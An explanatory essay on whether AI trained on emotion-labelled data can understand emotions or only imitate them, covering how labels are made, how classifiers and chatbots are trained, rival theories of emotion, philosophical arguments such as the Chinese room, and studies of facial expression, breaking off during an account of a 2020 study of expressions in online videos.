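# Can training AI on emotion-labelled data produce emotional understanding, or only mimicry?

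## What emotion-labelled data is and how AI is trained on it

Emotion-labelled data consists of images, recordings or text that someone has labelled with the name or rating of an emotion, such as a photograph labelled "anger" or a voice message scored for how pleasant the speaker sounds. Engineers in affective computing, the branch of computer science that deals with emotion, have long used such data to build systems that sort faces and voices into categories. Developers now also want chatbots and voice assistants to detect a user's mood and answer in a fitting tone. Researchers disagree about how much a system can learn about emotion this way, and whether "understanding" is a fair word for the result.

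Handshake, a company that sells training data to OpenAI and other AI laboratories, sought improvisers to provide emotional material for an AI company it did not name. Its job advertisement, *Improv Actor* (2026), dated 6 March, offered $74 an hour for pairs of performers to meet over video and improvise a scene from a light prompt. Handshake wanted people who could "recognize, express, and shift between emotions" convincingly and keep to a character's "emotional logic" throughout a scene.

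Field (2026) reported the recruitment in the Verge article *AI companies want to harvest improv actors’ skills to train AI*. Handshake declined to comment, and its advertisement did not state the recordings' purpose. Field connected the project with the spread of voice assistants that speak with realistic inflection, and with the laboratories' efforts to fix "jagged" models, which do well at some complex tasks but fail at some simple ones. Semafor, summarising the story, attributed many such failures to a shortage of labelled data. One improviser on Reddit guessed that the project was for AI-generated video. Another thought it was for teaching AI human conversation in general, and had planned to sabotage the inputs.

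Suppose two of these performers play a frightened caller and a friend. The AI company then owns video of a skilled person who looks and sounds afraid but probably isn't. A model trained on thousands of such scenes might learn to recognise fear, infer its causes and predict what a frightened person will do next. Or it might learn only how performers behave when asked to seem afraid. Which of these it learns depends partly on what the data records, and it could be hard to tell from the model's behaviour which had happened.

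### What a label can record

A caller tells a friend "I'm fine" in a shaking voice. The caller is frightened but means to sound calm, so the felt emotion is fear and the intended emotion is calm. The perceived emotion depends on the listener. The friend hears fear, while a stranger who heard the same recording without context might hear sadness. "Fear", "calm" and "sadness" can all be accurate labels for this recording, depending on whether the label describes the felt, intended or perceived emotion.

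To label what people feel, researchers mostly have to ask them. In *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026) say they know of only two audio collections in which speakers rated their own emotions on numerical scales. In MuSE, people delivered monologues and then rated their valence (how negative or positive they felt) and activation (how calm or excited they felt). In IEMOCAP, speakers in acted conversations rated themselves after watching the recordings. Both sets of labels are self-reports made slightly after the speech.

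Intended emotion is much easier to write down, because in acted recordings the label is the instruction given to the speaker. For Emozionalmente, an Italian collection, 431 speakers performed anger, disgust, fear, joy, neutrality, sadness and surprise in 6,902 clips. A clip recorded under the instruction "fear" is labelled "fear" however it sounds. *Label Authority in Speech Emotion Recognition* (Giordano, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2026) used this collection because 829 listeners had also judged the clips, with five judgements per clip, so each clip has labels for both intended and perceived emotion. About two-thirds of the listeners' individual judgements matched the instruction. Neither set of labels records what the speakers felt while performing.

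El-Tawil and colleagues point out that most large collections label only perceived emotion. One such collection, MSP-Podcast, contains 151,654 segments of podcast speech from 2,172 speakers. Annotators can label a podcast without contacting the people on it, which presumably explains much of the imbalance.

Written text raises the same problem, without the shaking voice as a clue. Labat, Demeester and Hoste (2025), in *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz*, collected 2,148 customer-service dialogues from 179 participants, who believed they were typing to an automated agent while a human operator wrote the replies. Participants then labelled their own emotions in their first conversation, and outside annotators labelled the dialogues too. The two sets of labels differed notably, matching best on neutral messages, gratitude and anger. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read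 Our Emotions?*, found that outsiders came closest to the writers' own labels when a post named the feeling outright, with a word like "happy" or a phrase like "thank you". The caller's words, if typed out, would also name a state outright, but not the one the caller was in.

Handshake's scenes would come with a label for the intended emotion at most, and perhaps no label at all. The company promised performers wide latitude over tone and character, so unless a prompt named an emotion, someone would have to watch the scene afterwards and label the emotion they perceived.

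### Four ways of training on emotional material

Developers use emotional material to train AI in at least four ways. Classifiers need emotion labels in the strict sense, which are words or numbers that someone has attached to a face, voice or text to name or rate an emotion. Systems that produce emotional speech sometimes use these labels too. Language models can learn from ordinary text, which has no such labels. Developers also use ratings to make chatbots more empathetic, but these are a different kind of label because they grade a reply.

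An emotion classifier takes in a face or a voice and outputs an emotion. Giordano and colleagues built theirs in a common way, starting with a large speech network that other researchers had trained on unlabelled audio and leaving it unchanged. For each moment of a clip, the network produces 1,024 numbers that summarise the sound. In the simplest version, the researchers averaged these over the clip and fed the average to a small classifier, which gave a probability to each of the seven emotions. They then trained the small classifier on 4,142 clips, going through them 30 times and adjusting it so that its probabilities moved towards the labels. They tested it on 1,380 clips from speakers who were not in the training clips. The procedure is much the same for photographs of faces, but with an image network instead of a speech network.

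The quantity that training reduces is the cross-entropy loss,

L = −Σ p(c) log q(c),

where the sum runs over the emotion categories c, p(c) is the share of the label that belongs to category c, and q(c) is the classifier's probability for it. Take the "I'm fine" clip, and suppose that three of five listeners hear fear and two hear sadness, so that p is 0.6 for fear and 0.4 for sadness. A classifier that gives fear 0.5, sadness 0.3 and neutrality 0.1 has a loss of about 0.90 (using natural logarithms), not far above the lowest possible value of 0.67. Now replace the listeners' votes with the intended emotion and call it neutrality. The same output on the same audio has a loss of 2.30, and training will push the classifier away from fear. Nothing in the procedure tells the classifier which kind of emotion it is predicting. Whoever chose the labels settled that.

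Some classifiers predict positions on a scale instead of categories. El-Tawil and colleagues gave a speech network one output for activation and another for valence, then trained those outputs and the network's last three layers on the podcast annotators' ratings.

Systems that produce emotional speech work in the opposite direction, from label to audio. To train one, developers give it a sentence, an emotion label such as "sad", and a recording of someone reading the sentence sadly, then adjust the system until its own audio resembles the recording. The label usually names the emotion the speaker intended to convey. A user can later supply a new sentence with the same label. Developers can also omit the labels and let a system learn tone directly from recordings of people talking.

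The start-up Nuance Labs argues against training AI to match emotion labels. Its *Meet Emma, the First Nuplex Persona* (2026) describes a talking on-screen character whose voice and face come from one actress, recorded as she listened, reacted and spoke. The company says that optimising a system for an emotion label produces "a cartoon", while averaging over many people produces something muted. This is the company's account of its own product, and outsiders have little to check it against. The actress, Courtney Goffney, declined to explain how the company made Emma when Skinner interviewed her for Newsweek in *She Licensed Her Face to Nuance Labs. Then AI Emma Went Viral* (2026). One of the company's tests does show that the timing of replies can stand in for a label. On 1,785 questions from recorded conversations, the timing of the system's replies overlapped 89% with that of the people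 who had originally answered, against 35% for the next closest system. A system could succeed on this test by replying when a person would, without estimating what the other person feels.

Language models learn a great deal about emotion without annotators. During pretraining, a model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous amount of text. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* that tracking people's emotional states probably helps with this, because a frustrated customer writes differently from a satisfied one and a desperate character makes different choices from a calm one. The text does contain many informal labels, as when a novelist writes that a character was furious or someone on a forum writes that they are scared, but these come with an account of what happened before and after. Fiction must also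 include many cases where that context contradicts the label, such as a character who says they are fine when the narrator has made it plain that they are not.

Developers then train the model further to play an assistant. According to Sofroniew and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, developers cannot specify how the assistant should behave in every situation, so the model falls back on what it learned about people during pretraining. This can include emotional reactions that no developer intended to teach.

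Developers can also train for empathy on purpose at this later stage. In one method, people write or rewrite replies so that they sound more caring, and the model learns to imitate them. In another, people score or compare the model's replies, a second model learns to predict their scores, and the developers adjust the first model towards replies that would score well. The Chinese article *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"; 科技迷M, 2026) follows a worker, under the pseudonym Katya, who took such jobs after AI had automated much of her work in content marketing. On her first project, several hundred people wrote sample questions, ideal answers and long checklists of what made an answer ideal. On the next, she graded chatbots' conversations with real users, and an appropriate tone was one of several criteria.

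A grader comparing replies to the caller might prefer "You don't sound fine, has something happened?" to "Glad to hear it!" That preference contains no emotion word. It records which reply the grader thought was better for someone in the caller's state, and the grader may have misjudged that state. The score is also the same whether the grader thought the reply was accurate, kind, or simply pleasant to read.

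### Three theories of what an emotion is

How much any of this training could teach depends partly on what emotions are, and psychologists have not agreed on that.

Supporters of basic emotion theory hold that humans share a small set of emotions, usually listed as anger, disgust, fear, sadness, surprise and happiness, which evolution has preserved because they help with recurring situations such as danger or loss. *What is missing in the study of emotion expression?* describes the theory as positing a nearly one-to-one correspondence between each emotion and an organised pattern of behaviour. The best-known evidence comes from the psychologist Paul Ekman's work in Papua New Guinea. *Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions* recounts how members of a preliterate community there showed how they would look if, for example, their child had died, and Americans recognised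 the expressions with high accuracy. Researchers still use the approach and have extended it beyond the original six emotions. Keltner and Monroy (2026), in *The expression of awe*, treat awe as a basic emotion with its own pattern of mouth, gaze, voice and head movement, and claim "some degree of universality" for it. If the theory is right, the shake in the caller's voice is part of the pattern for fear, audible despite an attempt to hide it, and an annotator who writes "fear" is detecting something that exists independently of the annotator's judgement.

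According to the theory of constructed emotion, developed by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, fear has no fixed signature. The brain constructs each instance of emotion by interpreting bodily sensations, using the situation and concepts learned from language and culture. One person's fear on two occasions may therefore share no particular expression, tone or brain activity. Supporters can point to the variable neural signatures of human emotion, which Goldenberg (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, contrasts with the consistent patterns found inside a language model. *The relational ground of emotion* also cites a finding that even widely accepted facial expressions lack a common meaning without emotion words. If the theory is right, annotators do some constructing too when they apply a learned concept to an ambiguous sound, so their labels are weaker evidence about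 the speaker. Language may also be a more promising source than it first appears, because people learn many of their emotion concepts from it.

Appraisal theorists start from the situation. El-Tawil and colleagues summarise the theory as claiming that emotions arise from evaluations of novelty, pleasantness, relevance to one's goals and personal significance. When a firm announces that it is closing, an employee who needs the salary may feel dread, while one who had been hoping for a reason to leave may feel relief. A bare label such as "fear" leaves out the situation and the person's evaluation of it, though researchers can add some of this information back. El-Tawil and colleagues, for example, had a language model score each passage of speech from 1 to 5 for how much its content mattered to the speaker. For an appraisal theorist, the most useful facts about the caller may lie outside the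 recording. A friend who knows that the caller is dreading a biopsy result can expect fear before picking up the phone.

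## What separates understanding an emotion from imitating it

"Understanding an emotion" can mean at least five things: naming the emotion, producing its expression, reasoning about its causes and effects, caring about it or sharing it, and having felt it. People often have some of these without the others. For example, a friend who knows about a caller's biopsy can work out that the caller is afraid without caring much or ever having waited for a test result.

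### Five abilities, with grief as the example

A four-year-old at her grandfather's funeral sees her grandmother crying and says that Grandma is sad. She then suggests fetching Grandpa to cheer her up. The child has named the emotion correctly but has little idea what caused it or how long it will last.

In some places, families hire mourners to wail at funerals. The mourners show the signs of grief for someone they never met, perhaps more convincingly than the relatives do. A widower at the funeral may feel a great deal but keep a blank face throughout.

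A young bereavement counsellor who has never lost anyone may still know that anniversaries are hard, that relief after a long illness often brings guilt, and that mourners can be angry with the person who died. She can use this knowledge to predict when a client will have a bad week. The client's neighbour may reason poorly about emotions and say the wrong thing, but still care about her and bring soup every evening because he can't bear to think of her alone. And a man whose father has died may sleep badly and snap at colleagues for months, blame overwork, and realise only much later that he was grieving.

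Psychologists divide empathy along similar lines. Rubin, Arnon and colleagues (2024), in *Considering the Role of Human Empathy in AI-Driven Therapy*, distinguish cognitive empathy (recognising and understanding what someone feels), emotional empathy (sharing the feeling) and motivational empathy (concern for the person and readiness to help). They expected AI to recognise emotions well, but thought that the AI of the time lacked the other two kinds of empathy.

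Most people would say the counsellor understands grief if she can explain and predict it. But a client who tells her "you can't understand, you've never lost anyone" is also using the word correctly. He means the last of the five abilities, which she lacks. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) similarly distinguishes functional understanding, roughly the ability to use information appropriately across tasks, from the embodied, experiential kind that humans have. It denies that language models have the human kind. Some sceptics go further and deny that a model can grasp what emotion words mean at all, however well it uses them.

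### The argument that signs alone cannot teach meaning

The best-known version comes from the philosopher John Searle, whose *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) responded to a program from Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story of the kind it handled, a restaurant serves a man a burned hamburger, and he storms out without paying. People who hear this know without being told that he didn't eat the hamburger. The program could give the same answer, and some AI researchers concluded that it understood the story.

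Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined sitting in a locked room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of English rules for matching the symbols by their shapes. People outside pass in a story and questions in Chinese. Searle follows the rules and passes out symbols that are excellent answers to the questions, but he still has no idea that the story is about a restaurant or that anyone in it is angry.

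The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* sets out the reasoning in roughly this form, where "strong AI" is Searle's name for the view that a suitably programmed computer literally understands:

1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese that makes any system running it understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run that program without understanding Chinese.
3. Therefore strong AI is false.

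Supporters of the systems reply dispute the second premise. Searle is only one part of the system that runs the program, they argue, along with the rulebook, the stored symbols and the scratch paper. The whole system may therefore understand even if he doesn't, just as a person can understand English even though no single neuron does. Searle answered that if he memorised the rules and did every step in his head, he would be the whole system and still wouldn't understand.

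In *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980), the computer scientist John McCarthy rejected Searle's argument by comparing the memorised program to Dr Jekyll and the man carrying it out to Mr Hyde, two characters who share a body. Jekyll might understand Chinese even if Hyde doesn't. The philosopher David Cole added that if the people outside asked in Chinese what the room's occupant had eaten for breakfast, the reply wouldn't describe Searle's breakfast. These points seem enough to show that "nothing here understands" doesn't follow from "Searle doesn't understand". But they give no reason to think that something does understand, which was Searle's complaint.

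Functionalists hold that a mental state is defined by its causal role, meaning what brings it about and what it leads to, whatever material it is made of. On this view, a system that understood grief would have states that respond to news of a loss and lead to the right expectations, inferences and actions. Functionalists therefore reject the assumption behind Searle's second premise, that manipulating symbols by their shape could never amount to grasping what they mean. Searle replied that the man in the room supports this assumption, since he has the right inputs, outputs and program but doesn't understand. That reply depends on an intuition about a very strange room, and critics such as Ned Block and Steven Pinker doubt that such intuitions are reliable. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) reports an argument from Anders Søgaard that people often understand language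 unconsciously, so a system needn't be aware of understanding to understand.

Searle's argument applies to every program, so it doesn't help much with a question about training data. If he is right, labelled faces and voices can't help a program understand emotion any more than text can, and if he is wrong, the question of which data would help is still open.

The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller did address training data. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, define form as any observable realisation of language, such as marks on a page. They define meaning as a relation M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs (e, i) in which e is an expression and i is a communicative intent that someone can use e to convey. To understand is to recover i from e. Their argument then runs as follows:

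1. Meaning connects expressions to intents, and intents concern things outside language.
2. A language model's training data contains only form.
3. Form alone carries too little information for anyone to learn the connection.
4. Therefore a language model cannot learn meaning, however much text it gets.

They illustrate this with two people, A and B, stranded on separate islands, who send each other messages by underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers in B's place. It handles small talk well, but when A sends plans for a coconut catapult, it can only send the sort of praise B used to send, because it has never connected "coconut" or "rope" with anything. Then a bear attacks A, who begs for help making a weapon from some sticks, and the octopus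 can't offer anything useful. The systems reply doesn't apply to this case because the octopus is the whole system.

Emotional conversation falls somewhere between small talk, which Bender and Koller's octopus can fake, and A's request for help with a bear, which it can't. Suppose A writes that her brother has died. The octopus has seen B respond to bad news and sends something similar, which may well comfort her. Bender and Koller think small talk is easy to fake because its function is mainly social and the listener supplies the meaning. Condolences seem easy to fake for the same reasons. But if A then asks whether she should tell their mother, who has a weak heart, a stock reply is no longer enough.

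Functionalists can object to the first premise by arguing that part of what "grief" means is its connection with loss, love, funerals and time, and that text is full of those connections. Bender and Koller answer that relations among words, however deep, are only a kind of syntax unless something ties them to the world.

The third premise has held up less well. In 2019 Bender and Koller prompted the language model GPT-2 with the bear emergency, and it produced "You're not going to get away with this!" Current chatbots give sensible advice about bears, and about telling frail mothers bad news. Bender and Koller had argued that a system trained only on form would need to memorise infinitely many replies, because people always have new things to talk about, but models evidently learn something more compact. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a more modest version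 of the argument, that the octopus fails when a good answer depends on circumstances it cannot observe. Both a chatbot and a friend have this problem when they read a typed "I'm fine".

Emotion-labelled data matters most for the second premise, because it can contain more than form. Bender and Koller accept that a model could learn meaning from text combined with other information, to the extent that this information represents what speakers intend. They mention photographs, and records of conversations that include signs of emotional stress. A recording with the speaker's own rating of how they felt links a sound to something outside language. A post that an outsider read and labelled "sad" offers much less, because the outsider also had only the words. So the argument doesn't rule out learning about emotion from labels, but it makes the label's source important.

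Understanding a sentence by Bender and Koller's definition, which means recovering the speaker's intent, also falls short of emotional understanding. The frightened caller who says "I'm fine" intends to reassure. A listener could recover that intent perfectly and still miss the fear.

### The argument that understanding needs feeling or a body

Other sceptics would be unimpressed even by a model that reasoned flawlessly about grief. People respond well to AI-written empathy until they learn that an AI wrote it. The psychologist Anat Perry (2023), in *AI will never convey the essence of human empathy*, gives two explanations for this, which Tagesson and Stenseke (2024) quote and dispute in *Do you feel like (A)I feel?*. The first is that people want someone to share their pain or joy, and an AI has no feelings with which to share it. The second is that empathy takes time and emotional effort,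 so receiving it shows people that they matter to the giver, whereas an AI can offer sympathy to everyone without that effort.

Tagesson and Stenseke reply that empathy keeps its value even when the recipient has the wrong attitude to it. A parent's empathy, for example, is good for a child who doesn't believe in it. They also doubt that scarcity matters much, citing an experiment in which people who learned that empathy is unlimited became more empathic and more willing to hug a member of another group. They suggest that the people hugged would hardly think the hugs less genuine for that reason. They predict that people will come to accept empathy from AI systems that care about one particular person. In another experiment they cite, people told that a chatbot had caring motives rated it as more empathetic. That result shows that beliefs about a chatbot are easy to change, but not that the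 beliefs are true.

Perry's argument about effort applies to caring, but good reasoning can take little effort. A doctor who sees within ten seconds that a patient's irritability is really grief has understood the patient at least as well as one who needs an hour.

*In principle obstacles for empathic AI* (2021), by the philosopher Carlos Montemayor, the bioethicist Jodi Halpern and the philosopher Abrol Fairweather, objects on principle to replacing human empathy in medicine. It can be read as arguing from two premises: empathy requires experiencing emotion, and AI cannot experience it. According to San Francisco State University's *In New Paper, Faculty Members Argue AI Is No Substitute for Empathy* (2021), they conclude that simulating empathy with AI is impossible, and they also make the moral claim that patients in distress deserve human empathy.

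Critics mostly dispute the premise about what empathy requires. *Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings* points out that health care usually defines empathy as understanding a patient's feelings and communicating that understanding, and that an AI system could plausibly do both. How much more to require may depend on the job. *What Is Required for Empathic AI?* (2024) distinguishes care assistants, which mainly have to help, from settings such as psychotherapy, where it matters that patients feel someone cares about them. Defenders of the stricter standard can answer that a definition doesn't settle what patients need. *Why care resists coding*, for example, describes care as an embodied practice grounded in mutual vulnerability, though it says AI may be acceptable if it only assists an accountable clinician.

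The neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio explain why a body might matter in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019). They begin with homeostasis, the process by which living things keep temperature, energy and other conditions within survivable limits. Feelings help organisms do this. According to Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level*, they think today's robots lack feelings because nobody designed them to represent their own internal condition in the right way. A robot that could sense threats to its existence might have to develop something like feelings to survive.

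Their proposal is about how a machine could come to have feelings. Concluding that a machine without feelings can't understand other people's feelings requires the further premise that one must have had an emotion to know what it is about. The bereavement counsellor is some evidence against this premise for particular emotions, though she has presumably felt other losses.

Functionalists have a different objection. If an emotion is whatever plays a certain causal role, a chatbot might have one without a body, provided a written description of its own condition really governed its attention and plans. The psychologist Marzieh Zare replies in *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) that a model can ignore a sentence about a low battery, or a later sentence can contradict it, while a flat battery stops a robot regardless. For Zare, the condition must limit what the system can go on to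 do, however the system describes it. Zare allows that a text-based system could meet this requirement, but not just by describing its condition.

### Four human cases

One way to test these arguments is to study people who lack one of the usual ingredients of emotional understanding. Each case is evidence about only that ingredient, because none of these people lacks everything a language model lacks.

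Kim, Aheimer and colleagues (2021), in *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults*, asked sighted adults and adults blind from birth what colour familiar objects were, how likely two objects of the same kind were to share a colour, and why. The blind participants were less likely to answer "yellow" for bananas or "red" for stop signs. But both groups expected two bananas, or two stop signs, to match more often than two cars, and they gave similar explanations. The two groups also made similar inferences about invented objects. The blind participants' causal understanding was closer to that of the sighted participants than their factual knowledge was, which suggests that words can pass on more than isolated facts.

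That counts against the idea that one must experience a thing to reason well about it. It suggests that language can convey a good deal of understanding, but doesn't show that language alone is enough. Blind people learn words with other people, by asking questions and handling the objects being discussed. They also have other senses, so they know what it is to perceive a quality. A model that learned "grief" from text might have no comparable experience to build on.

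Some psychologists have proposed that people recognise expressions by subtly copying them and noticing the resulting feeling. Möbius syndrome, a condition present from birth that paralyses the face, offers a test of this narrower claim about the body. *Facial mimicry is not necessary to recognize emotion* (Rives Bogart and Matsumoto, 2010) compared 37 adults with the syndrome and 37 matched controls on an online recognition test and found the groups equally accurate. Those with more facial movement did no better than those with less. *Inability to move one's face dampens facial expression perception* (Japee, Jordan and colleagues, 2023) used more sensitive tests and did find people with the syndrome less efficient at extracting emotion from faces. Copying may therefore help a little without being necessary. The analogy with a model is limited, because people with Möbius syndrome have working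 bodies and emotional lives but lack a way of showing emotion, which a talking on-screen character has.

Psychopathy seems to separate knowing what others feel from caring about it. *The psychopathic individual* (Blair, Jones and colleagues, 1997) measured changes in skin conductance, a sign of arousal, as 18 prisoners with psychopathy and 18 without looked at pictures. The prisoners with psychopathy reacted less than the others to pictures of people in distress, but about as much to threatening pictures. *Theory of mind and psychopathy* (Richell, Mitchell and colleagues, 2003) found no general impairment in psychopathic participants on a test in which people see only a person's eyes and choose the word that best describes the person's state of mind.

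Recognising emotions and being concerned about them are not completely separate. Dawel, O'Kearney and colleagues (2012), in *Not just fear and sadness*, combined the results of many studies and found that psychopathy is associated with poorer recognition of several emotions in faces and voices. A lack of concern may therefore make people somewhat less accurate, perhaps because they are less attentive. The capacity to share feelings is not simply absent in psychopathy either. Meffert, Gazzola and colleagues (2013), in *Reduced spontaneous but relatively normal deliberate vicarious representations in psychopathy*, scanned 18 psychopathic offenders and 26 controls as they watched films of hands touching affectionately, painfully or in other ways. The offenders' brains responded less than the controls' in regions that were active when they experienced such touch themselves. The difference shrank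 markedly once the researchers told everyone to feel with the people in the films.

Chatbots may differ from psychopaths in two ways, though people sometimes compare them on the grounds that both read emotions without being moved by them. A person with psychopathy has been angry, bored and pleased, and can draw on this when judging others. He also has interests of his own, which partly explains why his indifference is dangerous. A language model doesn't obviously have such experiences or interests.

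Of these cases, alexithymia, a difficulty in identifying and describing one's own emotions, best supports the argument from feeling. *Alexithymia, not autism, predicts poor recognition of emotional facial expressions* (Cook, Brewer and colleagues, 2013) tested autistic and non-autistic adults with computer-blended faces. The more alexithymia participants had, the less precisely they could judge which emotion a face showed, but they were no worse at detecting that two expressions differed.

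One explanation is that people interpret others' emotions partly by reference to their own. But people with alexithymia, like the man who blamed overwork for his grief, do have emotions. They lack a clear grasp of which emotion is which, so their difficulty may lie in their emotion concepts, as a supporter of the theory of constructed emotion would probably expect. A language model would be the reverse case, with well-developed concepts and quite possibly no feelings, so we can't infer from alexithymia how well it would interpret others' emotions.

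### Whether a language model imitates anything

"Mimicry" needs defining as carefully as "understanding". The philosopher Éloïse Boisseau argues in *Imitation and Large Language Models* (2024) that language models neither imitate nor simulate in the strict sense. As Zare reports the argument, an imitator must have some behaviour of its own, to which it adds the imitation. A comedian who does an impression of a politician, for example, also has his own voice. Simulation depends on an observer and aims at knowledge, as when meteorologists run a model storm to learn about real ones. Boisseau concludes that the model's outputs are imitations and that the model is a device people use to make them. Similarly, a machine that stamps out artificial flowers produces imitations without imitating anything itself.

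Zare extends Boisseau's point about speech and understanding to emotion. A chatbot's condolence note would then be an imitation of a human one, even though the chatbot hadn't imitated a mourner. If that is right, "understanding or mimicry" is a poor choice of alternatives, because a model that doesn't mimic may still not understand.

One possible reply is that developers train chatbots to have a usual manner. A chatbot that writes one letter in the voice of a Victorian widow will normally go back to that manner afterwards, which looks a little like the comedian returning to his own voice. It is hard to say whether the usual manner is the model's *own* in the sense Boisseau needs. "Mimicry" is still useful in a looser sense, for reproducing the patterns of emotional language without tracking what the language is about, and researchers can test for that.

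### Observable marks of understanding

The biologist Giorgio Gilestro warns of a "mimicry trap". When something that people presume to be unintelligent behaves intelligently, they often accept the performance but dismiss it as imitation rather than evidence of intelligence. One of his examples is the eighteenth-century reception of the Black poet Phillis Wheatley. People can avoid the trap by saying in advance what would count as evidence of intelligence. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) takes a somewhat similar approach. It starts from the hypothesis that models merely memorise and reproduce patterns, then examines what evidence could overturn it.

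Four kinds of evidence seem most useful for telling whether a model understands an emotion or only imitates it. They all concern reasoning, so a model could provide all four without caring about anyone or having felt anything.

The most familiar test is transfer to new situations. A system that has only linked "grief" with funerals should struggle to recognise it in a lighthouse keeper whose lamp has been automated, or in a woman who mourns a rival she never liked. But models can pass such tests by using shortcuts. Bender and Koller describe how the language model BERT did well on a test of argument comprehension, then fell to chance when researchers added versions of the items with one part negated, so that the telltale words appeared equally often with either answer. Current models are also trained on so much text that it can be hard to be sure a situation is new to them.

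A model should also be sensitive to the causes of an emotion. Suppose a story says that a fishing boat has sunk with a woman's husband aboard, and the model predicts grief. If an added sentence reveals that he was in the pub that night instead, the prediction should change to relief, perhaps with some guilt about the rest of the crew. If the added sentence only changes the boat's colour, the prediction should stay the same. Testing a model on pairs of stories like these is more informative than asking for the likeliest emotion in a single story, which it could often get right from the word "sunk".

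Emotions are harder to interpret when cues conflict. Suppose a caller's words suggest calm but their shaky voice suggests fear. Always trusting the voice would be a mistake, because people's voices also shake when they are cold. A listener who understands emotion will consider what could have produced both cues, use what they know about the caller, and sometimes admit that they can't tell. A system that has learned only the most common label for a shaky voice will give the same answer for a biopsy patient and for someone waiting at a bus stop in the cold.

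The remaining evidence comes from inside the model. Two systems can give the same answers by different means, so it helps to know whether a model has an internal representation of an emotion and uses it. Researchers can test this by changing the representation and checking whether the model's behaviour changes, as Sofroniew and colleagues did with emotion concepts. Zare judges such evidence by four standards that the philosophers Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein proposed for beliefs in language models. A representation should be accurate, coherent (for instance, unaffected by rewording), uniform across subjects, and used, meaning that it helps determine what the model does. Zare finds the evidence for emotion strongest on use, partial on coherence and not yet sufficient on uniformity.

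Zare also concedes that changing an emotion concept might alter a model's behaviour simply because the model uses the concept to predict text. This is a serious problem for showing that the model has emotions, but a smaller one for showing that it understands them, because using the concept of grief to work out what a bereaved person will say or do next is a large part of understanding grief.

Zare argues that emotion representations can be judged only on whether they are appropriate, not on whether they are correct. That may be true of a model's own emotional states, if it has any, but it isn't true of its representations of someone else's. If a model represents the widower as numb when he is relieved, it has made a mistake, and the usual way to find out is to ask him.

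## Whether faces and voices show what a person feels

Most people would judge what the widower feels from his face and voice without asking him, and an annotator who has only a recording has to do the same. How accurate these judgments are depends on how closely expressions follow feelings, which psychologists have studied for over a century and still dispute.

Some of the dispute comes from treating separate questions as one. Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo (2025), in *Faking It Isn’t Making It*, distinguish three: what people's faces do when they feel something, how accurately observers infer the feeling, and how observers respond to the look of a face, whatever the person feels. Suppose a woman unwraps an ugly jumper from her aunt and smiles. To study the first question, a psychologist would record the woman's face and try to find out what she felt. To study the second, the psychologist would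 compare the aunt's guess with the woman's feeling. To study the third, the psychologist would look only at how the aunt reacts to the smile, which may please her even if it is just polite.

Most experiments have used photographs of people posing emotions they didn't feel. Dawel and colleagues point out that such photographs can be used to answer only the third question, because there is no feeling for the observer to get right or wrong. Researchers have nevertheless often described the results as accuracy in reading emotions. Dawel and colleagues also present data suggesting that many of the standard photographs don't look genuinely emotional to viewers.

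### The case that expressions are readable

In the 1960s Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen went to Papua New Guinea to test people who had seen few Western faces, in person or on film. If these people matched faces to emotions as Americans did, they couldn't have learned to do so from Western films. *Basic Emotion Theory and Social Constructivist Theory*, a textbook chapter, describes how participants heard a short story about an emotional event and chose the photograph that went with it. Most adults chose the expected photograph for all six basic emotions, though they had some trouble picking out fear when another face showed surprise. Children seemed to do even better.

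Ekman also ran the test in reverse, asking Americans to judge faces posed by members of the Fore, a people of the eastern highlands. The results were more mixed than the usual summary of "high accuracy" suggests. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reports that 34 American students watched videotapes of nine people and chose from six emotion words, so guessing would have been right about 17% of the time. The students chose the intended word 73% of the time for happiness, 68% for sadness, 51% for anger and 46% for disgust, but only 27% for surprise and 18% for fear.

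All these faces were posed, so the studies show what people think a grieving or angry face looks like. That is still some evidence about real faces. If two groups with little contact share an idea of how grief looks, one natural explanation is that grieving people in both groups look like that, at least sometimes.

Ekman had photographed the Fore of Papua New Guinea in daily life and labelled the emotion in each face using what he knew of the situation. When later researchers showed these photographs to Trobriand Islanders, who also live in Papua New Guinea, the islanders didn't choose Ekman's labels more often than chance. Trobrianders also tend to read the wide-eyed, gasping face, which Western psychologists call fear, as a threat.

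Today's supporters of basic emotion theory no longer limit it to six facial expressions. In *Emotional Expression* (2019), Keltner, Sauter, Tracy and Cowen cite dozens of studies in support of more than 20 emotions, which people signal through patterns that unfold over time and involve more than the face. Keltner and Cordaro had already given up the assumption that expressions must be momentary and facial, as Emotion Researcher's *Debate* records. The proposed expression of embarrassment, for example, includes a controlled smile, a head that turns away and down, and a hand that touches the face, so a photograph of the smile alone would leave out most of it.

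This is a reasonable reply to critics who test the theory on still photographs, but it also weakens much of the older evidence for the theory, which came from still photographs too. A pattern that can include voice, posture, gaze and timing has many possible variants, so researchers need to say in advance which ones would count against the theory.

Alan Cowen, then at the University of California, Berkeley, and Google, and his colleagues went beyond posed photographs in a study published in Nature in December 2020. Scientific American's *A Smile at a Wedding and a Cheer at a Soccer Game* describes the method. English-speaking raters in India watched 186,744 YouTube clips of one to three seconds and labelled the expressions from a list of emotion words. The team used these ratings to train a neural network to apply 16 labels, such as "triumph", "pain" and "doubt", to moving faces. A second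 network sorted three million videos from 144 countries into 653 social contexts, such as weddings and weightlifting, based on what was visible in them. The researchers then ran the first network on the same videos to see which expressions appeared in which contexts.

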